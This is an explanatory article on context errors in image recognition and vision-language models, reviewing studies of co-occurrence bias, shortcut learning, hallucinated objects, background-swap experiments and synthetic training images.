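# Context errors in object recognition and in synthetic training images

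## What context errors are and why training produces them

Object recognition is the task of identifying the objects in an image by computer. Today's programs for this are neural networks, which take in an image's pixels and output a probability that each category on a list is present. Engineers train these networks on large collections of labeled photographs, in which some things often appear together, such as boats and water or microwaves and ovens. How often two things appear in the same image is called their co-occurrence, and a network learns these patterns along with the objects themselves. An object's context is everything else in the image, including the background, the setting, and other objects. A context error is a wrong output that results when the network relies on what usually accompanies an object instead of what the image shows.

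Image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions, also learn from photographs and pick up the same associations. Engineers now use generated pictures to train recognition networks, so an association in the photographs can pass into a generator, then into its pictures, and then into a network trained on them.

Skis are the clearest example. COCO-Stuff is a public collection of everyday photographs with labels for 171 kinds of object and material. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 2,180 images in its training set that show skis with a person (co-occurring images) and 29 that show skis without one (exclusive images). Their paper reproduces *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, in which Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary classifier on the collection and scored it separately on the two kinds of image.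 They used average precision, which is calculated by ranking all test images by the classifier's probability for "skis". The score is high if the real ski images are at the top, and a perfect ranking scores 100. (The average over categories is called mean average precision, or mAP.) The classifier scored 91.5 on skis when a person was in the image and 2.8 when no person was.

The two numbers are not quite comparable. Kim and colleagues report that one test set has 984 co-occurring ski pictures and the other has only 9 exclusive ones, each mixed with the same 39,511 pictures that contain no skis. Nine pictures are much harder to rank above all the others than 984, so even an unbiased classifier would probably score lower on them. But when Singh and colleagues changed the training method, the score on the same nine pictures rose from 2.8 to 27.0, while the score with a person present hardly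 changed (91.2). A good part of the failure therefore came from training, though nine pictures are too few to show exactly how much.

Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) still open *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* with the example of skis without people. They acknowledge that recent vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text, may be more robust because of the scale of their training, but add that many industrial applications use smaller specialized networks.

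### Three ways to go wrong

When an image contains one object, a network can wrongly predict another object or a whole scene that usually appears with it. For example, it may predict a skier or snow from skis in a shop window. Singh and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts a refrigerator in a kitchen with a microwave but no refrigerator.

A model can also report an object because the scene suggests it. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests VLMs on pictures where object and setting do not match. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is given a picture of a baseball field. It correctly reports that there is no car, but then reports a sports ball that is not there. In VLMs, this error is usually called object hallucination. When an image generator adds something that nobody asked for, "unrequested object" is a better term, because the object really is in the picture.

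A model can also miss an object because its usual context is absent, as with the skis without a skier. In another picture from Li and colleagues, which shows an office with a large train in it, GPT-5 found the computer mouse but missed the train. An incongruous context is a setting in which an object is rarely found.

In practice, inferred companions and scene-driven hallucinations are hard to tell apart. A hallucinated refrigerator in a kitchen might come from the microwave or from the tiles and the counter, and finding out which would require removing the microwave or moving it to a garden. Misses are the opposite error. A system could avoid every hallucination by denying anything doubtful, but it would then miss many objects, so a fair test has to include both present and absent objects.

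### When context is good evidence

Context is still useful for recognizing objects. A thin dark line under a person on a white slope, for example, is very likely a ski. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background "spurious". They tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, on a picture of a car. CLIP's top guess was "plug" (46%) for a tight crop of the car and "car" (80%) for the whole picture. They also describe an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, in which a classifier using only backgrounds correctly named nearly 75% of the images that a classifier using only objects had got wrong.

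The same paper also has cases where context makes recognition worse. CLIP identified an apple with 99% confidence in a cropped image but called it a tennis ball, with 89% confidence, in the full picture. A cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa could be mistaken for a snow leopard. Context therefore helps when the object is small, blurred or half hidden and the setting is typical, but misleads when the setting is unusual. These errors are most needless when the object is clear enough to identify without context.

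Bayes' rule puts both situations into one line. Write the chance of skis as odds, so that 1:20 means one picture with skis for every twenty without. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × object evidence × context evidence

The object evidence is how many times more often pixels like these appear in pictures with skis than in pictures without them. The context evidence is the same ratio for the surroundings. All the numbers in the table are invented, with prior odds of 1:20 throughout.

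| Picture | Object evidence | Context evidence | Posterior odds | Probability of skis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis, with a person | 20 | 10 | 10:1 | 91% |
| The same skis, no person | 20 | 1/15 | 1:15 | about 6% |
| Sharp close-up of skis, no person | 2,000 | 1/15 | 6.7:1 | 87% |
| Busy ski slope, no skis visible | 1/2 | 100 | 2.5:1 | 71% |

The ski pixels are identical in the top two rows, but the different context lowers the probability of skis from 91% to about 6%, which causes a miss. In the bottom row, the pixels are weak evidence against skis, but the slope outweighs them and causes a hallucination. Strong object evidence, as in the close-up, avoids these errors because the context then hardly matters.

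There is no mistake in the arithmetic of the second row. Context factors of 10 and 1/15 are what one gets if about 94% of ski pictures show a person and about 9% of other pictures do. In a world with those frequencies, and with pixels that really carry no more than a factor of 20, 6% is the correct answer. It becomes a context error when the network meets pictures with other frequencies, or when the ski pixels would have supported a factor of 2,000 and the network extracted only 20 from them. (Li and colleagues describe the VLM case in much the same terms. They split the image into the region of the object and the rest, and argue that the rest dominates the answer when the evidence from the region is weak.)

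The formula also assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent given the label. Among pictures with skis, for example, the look of the skis must not depend on whether a person is there. In real photographs it does depend on this, because skis on a skier are often seen from the side and partly covered by boots and snow, while skis alone often lean against a wall. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without people appear from more varied viewpoints than skateboards with them. Part of any gap between co-occurring and exclusive photographs may therefore come from unfamiliar views of the object rather than the missing companion, and testing on unaltered photographs cannot separate the two causes.

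The table also exaggerates the effect of context. Singh and colleagues divided the average predicted probability of an object when its companion is present by the average when it is absent. For skis and a person the ratio was 2.28, and Kim and colleagues got 2.21 when they repeated the measurement. In the invented example it is almost 15. Their averages rest on a held-back fifth of the training photographs, which would contain only about six pictures of skis without a person, so the real ratio is uncertain.

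### What average loss leaves unpunished

A classifier network learns something like Bayes' rule through training. The program passes a batch of photographs (200 in these experiments) through the network and compares the resulting probabilities with the labels. It uses the comparison to compute a loss, a number that grows as the probability given to the right answer shrinks. It then shifts every adjustable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps for each batch and goes through the whole collection many times. This procedure, called gradient descent, is used to reduce the average loss over the training set.

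Average error weights each kind of picture by how common it is. If 95% of ski images show a person, a network that fails on all the others misses 5% of ski images. In COCO-Stuff the share is even smaller, because only 29 of the 2,209 pictures with skis have no person. That is 1.3% of the ski pictures and 0.035% of all 82,783 training pictures. A cue such as the person, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means, is called a shortcut, and relying on this one adds very little to the average error.

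The usual test does not expose it either, because the test photographs have the same mix as the training photographs. Kim and colleagues compared nine training methods on COCO-Stuff. For the twenty categories most dependent on a companion, mAP on exclusive images ranged from 23.9 to 29.0. On the full test set, mAP ranged only from 55.0 to 55.7. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for regression, there is a trade-off between a model's reliance on such a correlation and its test loss, so some reliance can improve the score as long as the test data resemble the training data. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the object-context combination where the model does worst, exposes this reliance better.

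Changing the weighting changes the result, as it should if the weighting is to blame. When Singh and colleagues multiplied the loss on exclusive images by ten, mean average precision rose from 24.5 to 30.4 on those images and fell from 66.2 to 60.8 on co-occurring ones. Kim and colleagues found nearly the same trade-off. The effect is modest, since most of the gap remained even with a tenfold weight.

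One reason may be that the 5% argument counts mistakes, while the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With the invented probabilities of 91% and 6% and a 95-to-5 mix, the rare pictures account for about 60% of the loss on skis. Within the category, training therefore pushes the network to get the rare pictures right, at least until it fits them. But a network can get 29 training pictures right without learning what skis look like.

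### Why the shortcut stays when the object would suffice

Average loss explains a shortcut easily enough if the object is hard to make out. It is less obvious why training should keep one when the object alone determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, took up exactly this case. They restricted themselves to tasks made deliberately easy by five conditions:

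- the object features predict the label perfectly;
- their distribution is the same in training and in use;
- given the label, the background is independent of the object features;
- the background takes only two values in training, say grass and sand;
- object and background reach the classifier as separate inputs, not mixed together.

Nagarajan and colleagues then studied linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. In the simplest version, with one number for the object and one for the background, the ideal classifier puts no weight on the background, however strong the correlation. "Ideal" here means the maximum-margin classifier, whose dividing line stays as far as possible from the nearest training points. Gradient descent on separable data approaches this classifier if it runs forever. The failure must therefore come from something this simple case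 leaves out, and they found two such things.

One they call a geometric skew. With realistic object features, separating more pictures takes larger weights, presumably because a larger collection contains more awkward examples; they observe this on standard image sets and do not explain it. Maximum-margin training prefers the smallest weights that do the job. Now compare two solutions. A classifier can separate all the pictures by the object, which takes large weights. Or it can separate the common combinations by the background and use the object only for the few exceptions, which takes much smaller ones. The second is cheaper. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone divided by the size needed for everything. With background values of +1 and −1, the weight *w* on the background obeys

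1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

As the exceptions become rarer, *r* shrinks and the lower bound on *w* rises toward 1, the value at which a reversed background is enough to flip the answer. At *r* = 0.04, the lower bound is already 0.6. As the correlation disappears, *r* approaches 1 and the upper bound forces *w* toward zero.

The other, which they call a statistical skew, arises even in the toy case because training time is finite. In the early steps every picture has about the same loss, so the weights move along the plain average of the data. If a fraction *p* of the pictures follows the usual pattern, that average pushes the background weight up in proportion to 2*p* − 1, which is 0.9 for *p* = 0.95 and zero for an even split. Later steps correct this, but they shrink as the loss shrinks. The background's share of the output falls only as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so halving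 it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

To check this on real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a set of pictures in which a spurious mark matched the label in one half and conflicted with it in the other. They then copied the matching half until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Copying adds no new shapes, so it doesn't change the geometry. The networks trained on the copied set still relied more on the mark, both for handwritten digits and for small color photographs.

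Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, make the less favorable assumption that the object features are noisy. They study overparameterized networks, which have more than enough adjustable weights to fit every training picture without error. Such a network can memorize an exception by fitting incidental details of that picture that help with no other. A network that relies on the shortcut has to memorize only the exceptions, whereas one that relies on the noisy object features has to memorize a fixed fraction of all the pictures. Memorizing also requires larger weights, and training favors small ones, so training again favors the shortcut if exceptions are few.

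CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is correlated with being female. When networks were trained on it with extra weight on the rare groups, the smallest had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Average error improved with size, but worst-group error passed 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. Size alone doesn't explain this, because with plain average loss, worst-group error was high at every size. Discarding most of the common pictures until the groups were equal in size did work, and a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

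It is unclear how much of this applies to skis. The proofs concern linear models. The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues requires exceptions to make up no more than about 0.05% of the data, far below the 1.3% for skis, though their simulations show the effect at 10% under other settings. Nagarajan and colleagues assume the same independence condition as the Bayesian account, and photographs violate it. They also say that deep networks will fail in further ways on real tasks. Still, both papers suggest changing the balance of combinations in the training set, and the copying experiment suggests that adding more pictures of the usual kind, with nothing new in them, can strengthen a shortcut.

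### Where the labels of generated images come from

Generating pictures looks like an easy way to restore the balance. Someone writes a prompt, often by filling in a template such as "a photo of class-name in context-name", which Liang and colleagues use for one of the methods they compare. The prompt goes to a diffusion model, which has been trained to predict the random noise added to pictures. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step, with the prompt steering the prediction. A setting called guidance makes the model follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety, including variety of contexts. The picture, labeled with the class name from the prompt, then goes into a training set, which may also contain photographs. A recognition model trained only on generated images is called a synthetic clone.

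The label "skis" on a synthetic picture records only the one object that the prompt asked for, and nobody has looked at the picture. If the prompt was "a photo of skis", the picture may well contain a skier, because most of the ski photographs the generator learned from did. If the training set treats unlabeled categories as absent, the picture is then wrongly labeled as containing no person. If the set gives each picture only one label, the label isn't formally wrong, but the set has gained another ski picture with a person in it.

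Liang and colleagues asked a generator for rare combinations, in this case objects without their usual companions, but it did not always produce them. They therefore ran every picture through a segmentation model, which assigns a category to each region of an image, and kept only pictures in which the model found the object but not the companion. Removing the person from an existing photograph does not always work either. Inpainting fills a masked part of an image with generated content and leaves the rest untouched, and in their example the skis end up floating in the air. An image-level check, which tests whether one image is correct, can catch each of these defects because they are visible in a single picture. However, a thousand flawless pictures of skiers would all pass that check, and only a dataset-level check, which tests whether the object-context combinations in the whole set are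 balanced, would show that skis never appear alone.

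## Evidence from unaltered photographs

The most direct way to look for context errors is to give a model photographs of objects outside their usual surroundings and count its mistakes. Because the photographs are unedited, the same mistakes could happen in real use. But the light, camera, angle and distance also change along with the surroundings, as with skis photographed without a skier. How well researchers can separate these causes depends on how they choose the photographs.

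### Cows on a beach and animals at new cameras

In a well-known example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial image-labeling service. For cows in a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another cow by the water, the top five included "mammal" but not "cow". These three hand-picked pictures only illustrate the problem. "Cow" may have been the sixth label, and all five labels for the beach picture may well be correct.

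Their main experiment is more systematic. It uses camera traps, which stand at a fixed spot in the wild and take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. All pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses what to show. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, a region small enough for the same species to occur throughout. They trained a classifier on pictures from even-numbered days at ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same ten and on pictures from nine new locations. Alternating the days kept the seasons from affecting the comparison. They used the twentieth location to help decide when to stop training.

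| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

The error on whole pictures more than doubled at new locations. The classifier may have learned which animals to expect in front of each background. Every location has its own mix of species, so a particular rock or bush could help the classifier guess the species there but not elsewhere.

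Cropping the pictures to the animal halves the gap in error between new and familiar locations, but it should remove most of the gap if unfamiliar backgrounds were the only cause. Cropping also shows the classifier where the animal is and enlarges it, which helps at every location. Error fell by 11 points at familiar locations and by 21.5 points at new ones. Only the additional 10.5 points could come from hiding an unfamiliar background, and enlargement may explain some of those, since new locations had more errors to correct. The ratio of error at new locations to error at familiar ones even grew, from 2.2 on whole pictures to 2.4 on crops.

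Something other than the distant background must therefore explain the rest. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and Beery and colleagues count overall lighting among the things that change between locations. They also show the classifier mistaking a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon, and another bobcat for a cat. Neither mistake looks like a context error. They think the overall mix of species probably does not account for the loss, because it was similar in the two test sets.

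More pictures from the same cameras barely improved accuracy at new locations. It was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% when Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped pictures from each training location. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, although they expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap in accuracy between training locations and new ones.

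Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than identifying them did. A detector, which draws boxes around the animals it finds, had an mAP of about 77 at familiar locations and 70 to 71 at new ones. This mAP is calculated from ranked boxes instead of ranked images. The cameras often take several frames in a row, and using the detector's most confident frame from each sequence raised mAP to about 85 at both kinds of location.

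These results are out of date as a measure of classifier accuracy, but researchers still use the image collection. *WildIng* (2026) combines it with pictures from the Serengeti to study how a change of region affects recognition, and lists poor light, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and animals very close to the camera among its difficulties. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes the collapse of accuracy in some new regions both to new backgrounds and to species that were absent from training. A poor score in a new region is therefore even weaker evidence of context errors than the 2018 results.

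### Household objects in random rooms

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately broke the usual associations in *ObjectNet*, using real photographs. They paid online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each picture, their software randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. It drew a box on the worker's phone to show how the object should lie. The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and 50,000 remained after checks. These show 313 kinds of object, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet.

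This design is useful because the rooms are chosen at random. A chair is about as likely to be in the bathroom as in the living room, so the room doesn't help to predict the object. With four rooms to choose from, about a quarter of the butcher's knives should still be in a kitchen. The collection is only for testing, and its license forbids tuning a model on its pictures, so that no model can learn its peculiarities.

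Barbu and colleagues tested six networks from 2012 to 2018 that were trained on ImageNet. On the categories that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap stayed large.

Context explains only part of this drop. Barbu and colleagues report that each of the three controls lowers accuracy, and only the room is context in the sense used here. An upside-down chair photographed from above is unfamiliar in any room. They also acknowledge that some correlations remain, since people hold certain objects more often than others and some kinds of object tend to have particular colors.

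Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, also objected that ObjectNet pictures often show several objects, while a typical ImageNet picture shows only one. If a picture is labeled "spoon" and the network names the cup next to it, the answer counts as wrong, but it is not a context error because the network has correctly recognized another object in the picture.

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labeled object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole pictures. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published, because their networks did better on whole pictures than his. He suspects that they gave each network several altered copies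 of every picture, which he did not do.

A gain of 10 to 15 points is about a quarter to a third of the original drop, which gives a rough idea of how much context can matter. In his earlier paper, Borji also considers a generous case in which cropping would add 30 points to the best published results. That would be two thirds of a 45-point drop, leaving a gap of at least 15 points. Context errors account for only part of even the lower estimate, because cropping removes the misleading room and the competing objects but also makes the object larger in the network's input.

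Borji compares cropped ObjectNet pictures with whole ImageNet pictures. Cropping can also improve accuracy in familiar settings, as it did with the camera-trap pictures. If it does so on ImageNet, comparing cropped pictures from both datasets would show a smaller recovery. But cropping also removes helpful context, so misleading context may do more harm than the net gain suggests.

Cropping leaves other difficulties in place, including unusual rotations, atypical specimens and bad pictures. While drawing his boxes, Borji also found wrong labels and objects that he considered extremely difficult for people to recognize, such as a tennis racket and a shovel. These can't be the main explanation for the networks' errors, because people scored about 95% in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, although the task there was somewhat different: naming the objects in a scene. Borji agrees with Barbu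 and colleagues that the networks do far worse on ObjectNet, but disagrees about why.

### Companion objects in everyday photographs

Neither collection shows how much a classifier depends on one particular companion object. Singh and colleagues measured this by sorting the existing photographs in COCO-Stuff. Their bias score, which was 2.28 for skis, is the average predicted probability of an object when its companion is present divided by the average when it is absent. A high score for skis and a person means that recognizing skis depends on the person, but it does not measure whether recognizing the person depends on the skis.

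To pair each object category with a context, they considered every other category that appeared in at least 20% of its pictures and chose the one with the highest score. They then kept the twenty objects with the highest scores. The mAPs of 66.2 on co-occurring images and 24.5 on exclusive ones are for these twenty categories. Kim and colleagues, who had to write all the code from scratch, got 65.0 and 23.9.

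The individual pairs are more informative than the average. In the table, the picture counts come from Kim and colleagues, and the average precision comes from Singh and colleagues.

| Object and companion | Bias score (Singh / Kim) | Training pictures (with / without companion) | Test pictures (with / without) | Average precision (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, dining table | 1.76 / 1.85 | 3,186 / 3,140 | 1,449 / 1,514 | 68.1 / 33.0 |
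| Clock, building | 2.39 / 1.97 | 1,410 / 1,691 | 835 / 840 | 84.5 / 49.6 |
| Toaster, ceiling | 3.70 / 1.98 | 60 / 91 | 30 / 44 | 5.0 / 7.6 |
| Tennis racket, person | 4.15 / 1.26 | 2,336 / 24 | 1,180 / 10 | 97.6 / 53.5 |
| Skateboard, person | 7.36 / 3.41 | 2,473 / 38 | 1,068 / 24 | 91.3 / 14.8 |
| Baseball glove, person | 339.15 / 31.32 | 1,834 / 19 | 820 / 9 | 91.0 / 12.3 |

The bias score is even less certain for baseball gloves than for skis, because the held-back fifth of the training set would contain only about four gloves without a person. Unsurprisingly, a newly trained classifier gave a score ten times lower. Even so, 18 of the 20 objects that Kim and colleagues identified were the same, although the companion sometimes differed (for skis, snow instead of a person).

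The rows for cups and clocks are the most interesting because something other than a shortage of examples must cause their 35-point gaps. The two test sets for each object are about the same size, so the objection about the nine exclusive ski pictures does not apply. The classifier also had enough exclusive pictures to learn from, with about as many cups without a table as with one.

One possible cause is that a table is real evidence for a cup, so a missing table counts against a cup, however many cups appear elsewhere. Another is that cups are harder to see away from tables. Similarly, a clock in a living room is often a small disc on the wall, while one on a tower may fill the picture. Singh and colleagues mention small objects and poor lighting among the common reasons for failure.

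Pictures that even an improved classifier gets wrong give some support to this second explanation. Singh and colleagues' best-known remedy divides the features that the network computes before its final layer into two halves. When a biased object appears without its companion, the program trains only one half on the picture and fills the other with an average. Kim and colleagues tested this method on 217 pictures of a microwave without an oven. In 3 of them, it recognized the microwave and the ordinary classifier did not. Both failed in 131, more than half of the total, and many of those microwaves may simply be hard to make out.

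Other results show that training matters as well. Singh and colleagues kept the number of training pictures for each biased object constant and varied the share of exclusive ones. A larger share improved every method they tried on exclusive test pictures. The test pictures stayed the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the improvement. (The generated pictures of Liang and colleagues are an attempt to raise this share artificially.)

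They also tested their classifiers on UnRel, a collection of 1,071 photographs of unusual scenes, such as a cat on a skateboard. Only three of the biased categories occur in it. Kim and colleagues took these to be skateboards, cars and buses. The split features raised mAP from 42.0 to 52.1 in the original study and from 43.0 to 49.9 in the reproduction. The benefit therefore extends to photographs from another source, although this evidence covers only three categories.

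### Searching the web for hallucinations

The gap in COCO concerns objects that a classifier misses. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) looked for the opposite error in VLMs, where a model reports an object that is not in the picture. It searched for such pictures in ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, covering 380 kinds of object and three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. Each model was asked whether it could see the object and had to answer yes or no.

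Nobody can put 380 questions to a model about billions of pictures, so the search has to begin where errors are likely. Augustin and colleagues used two methods for this. In DASH-LLM, a language model writes 50 descriptions per object of scenes that might mislead a VLM, without mentioning the object itself. DASH-OPT starts from the same descriptions, but a diffusion model turns each of them into a picture. The program then adjusts the diffusion model's input to make this sum as small as possible:

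−log *p*(the VLM answers "yes") − log(1 − *p*(a detector finds the object))

The first term shrinks as the VLM becomes more confident that the object is there. The second grows if the object really appears, which keeps the program from simply drawing the object. The resulting picture misleads this particular VLM and is used only as a search query.

The remaining steps are the same for both methods:

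1. For each description or generated picture, the program retrieves the 20 most similar images from the web collection.
2. It discards those in which the detector finds even a weak sign of the object and keeps those that mislead the VLM.
3. For each image that is left, it retrieves 50 similar ones and applies the same filter.
4. It groups the successful images into clusters, so that each cluster shows an error that recurs across similar pictures.

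The searches produced more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images. These totals combine six separate searches, so an image that misled several models can count more than once. DASH-OPT found more images than DASH-LLM for every model, for example 221,700 against 99,300 for PaliGemma. To check the automatic filter, Augustin and colleagues looked at ten of PaliGemma's DASH-OPT images for each object. The object was visible in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were unclear.

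The totals don't measure how often VLMs hallucinate, because the program looks for pictures that mislead them. Not all of these hallucinations are context errors. Many look like context errors, as when PaliGemma reports a water cannon in pictures of fireboats, a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) on bare mountainsides or a cello next to sheet music. But it also reports leopards in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the existence of "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, may play a role. One version of LLaVA-NeXT reports a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs and of bare feet, with no obvious link to anything that usually appears alongside a dam.

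Many of the images also misled models that the search had not targeted. The share ranged from 60% for one version of Prismatic, a family of research models, to 11% for Llama 3.2-VL. Some of this difference could come from how readily each model says yes, so Augustin and colleagues also measured how often each one recognized objects that were present. Llama 3.2-VL did so in 80% of cases and the Prismatic model in 83%, so readiness to say yes explains little of the difference. The size of the language model hardly mattered, since versions of Qwen2-VL with about 7 and 72 billion adjustable weights had rates of 19% and 18%. Replacing the part of Prismatic that processes the image lowered its rate from 60% to 43%, but that version also recognized fewer of the objects present (77%).

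Augustin and colleagues then built a test, DASH-B, from over 1,300 images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had reported an object that wasn't there. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each image. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model and the best they tested, correctly answered that the object was absent in 76.7% of these images, while PaliGemma 2 did so in only 40.9%. PaliGemma 2 had scored 97.3% on POPE, an older and easier test built from COCO photographs. These models were current in early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

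The exact cause is uncertain even for the clusters that look like plain context errors. Photographs of sheet music may also share a wooden music stand, warm indoor light or a certain camera angle, and any of these could make PaliGemma report a cello. To test whether the sheet music is the cause, someone would have to remove it from a photograph, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again.

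## Experiments that change or remove the background

Researchers can test whether the background causes an error by changing it and leaving the object as it was. They cut the object out, either with a rectangular box or along its outline, and show it on plain black or paste it into another picture. They can also delete the object and keep only what surrounded it. If a network recognizes a bird in the original photograph but not in front of a new background, an unfamiliar view of the bird can't be the reason, because the bird looks the same in both. But cut-outs have rough edges, and their size and lighting often don't fit the new picture, so the network may fail for these reasons instead. The experiments here mostly test classifiers. Whether a VLM infers a whole scene from an isolated object is a separate question.

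### Backgrounds without objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the bounding box of every labeled object in a large part of ImageNet and trained AlexNet, an early network that is weak by today's standards, on what was left. It named the missing object in 14.4% of the test pictures, while random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time.

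Volunteers also did the task, with the categories merged into 127 broader ones. On backgrounds alone, they were right 18.4% of the time and the network 41.7%. On pictures cropped to the object, the volunteers did better, at 81.3% against the network's 75.3%. The background comparison favors the network because it had been trained on 289,031 blacked-out pictures, while the volunteers only had to know the categories.

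Training on backgrounds shows that they contain information about the missing object, but not that an ordinary network uses it. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on whole photographs and tested it on the same 1,000-category backgrounds, where it scored only 3.8%. That is still far above chance, and the black rectangles, which were absent from its training images, probably lowered its score.

The shape of the rectangle also provides information about the missing object, because a long, low box fits a snake better than an owl. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect on nine broad categories from ImageNet, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black scored about 23% on pictures with the object removed, where guessing gives 11%. Its training images had no backgrounds, so it must have used something like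 the size of the box. A network trained on backgrounds scored 50.3% on new backgrounds and 49.1% on unaltered photographs.

For these backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues covered the object with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the picture. They avoided inpainting with a neural network because it might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect, which would have restored the association the experiment was supposed to remove.

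### Objects on borrowed backgrounds

In the more important part of their experiment, Xiao and colleagues cut out each object along its outline and pasted it onto the background of another photograph, from either the same category or a random category. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 network design after training on each of three sets of unaltered photographs.

| Test picture | Trained on nine categories | Trained on nine categories, four times as many pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet |
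|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 86.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from the same category | 73.8% | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 53.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The second row controls for the effects of editing. A dog pasted into another dog's background has the same rough edges as a dog pasted into a fish's, but its surroundings are still typical of a dog's. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure dependence on the background as the difference between the second and third rows, which is 20.2, 14.3 and 6.0 points for the three networks.

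Comparing random backgrounds directly with unaltered photographs would exaggerate the effect of the background. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 19.9 points in that comparison, but it loses 13.9 even when the new background fits the object. The objection that pasting causes the drop is therefore largely right for this network, though the background accounts for the remaining 6 points. For the other two networks, the background matters more than the pasting.

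Even the control may be imperfect, because a bird cut out of a blue sky can keep a thin blue rim that is hard to see against another sky but obvious on grass. Such edges could cause some of the remaining gap.

A network can be less accurate with a wrong background than with none. The network in the middle column scored 84.1% on objects against black and 75.6% on random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst case by searching for a background that would make the network output the background's category instead of the object's. They found one for 87.5% of the objects, and some insect backgrounds had this effect on up to 52% of the objects that were not insects. The 87.5% is the share of objects with at least one such background, and these combinations would be far rarer in ordinary use.

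In ordinary photographs, the background helps much more often than it hurts. Xiao and colleagues found that for about 35% of the photographs, the first network in the table classified the original correctly but got the object wrong on a random background. They describe these photographs as requiring the background, which is probably too strong for some of them, since accuracy falls by 12 points even when the new background fits the object. The original background misled the network in only 3% of the photographs, where the network recognized the object on a random background but not on the original.

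Training on random backgrounds removed most of the dependence on background. Accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds rose from 53.6% to 71.5%, almost the same as on pictures with fitting backgrounds (71.3%). Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Nearly all of that loss comes from training on edited pictures rather than from ignoring context, because a network trained on pasted pictures with fitting backgrounds reached only 75.0% on the same photographs.

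It is unclear why training on all of ImageNet reduced the gap so much. Xiao and colleagues found that using finer categories narrowed the gap by about 2 points, while adding more pictures of the same categories raised accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged. The more accurate networks they tested were generally better at guessing from backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong.

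### People looking at altered scenes

Context also misleads people when they see a picture only briefly. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, marked the position of an object in a COCO photograph, showed the picture for a fifth of a second, and asked online participants to name the object in one word. They ran ten such experiments with 80 people each.

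Context helped most with small objects. When participants saw only the contents of the box, they recognized 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest but by only 1.1 for the largest. Moderately blurring the surroundings made no difference, and neither did cutting the picture into four pieces and shuffling them, as long as the piece with the object stayed in place. Shuffling sixteen pieces, however, reduced accuracy. Replacing the scene with a meaningless texture that had similar low-level statistics eliminated the benefit.

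Zhang and colleagues then pasted objects into other photographs. People did worse when the new photograph came from another category than when the object had no context. A photograph from the same category helped with small objects, but less than the original surroundings had. Unnatural edges and wrong relative sizes may explain that difference, much as in the control by Xiao and colleagues.

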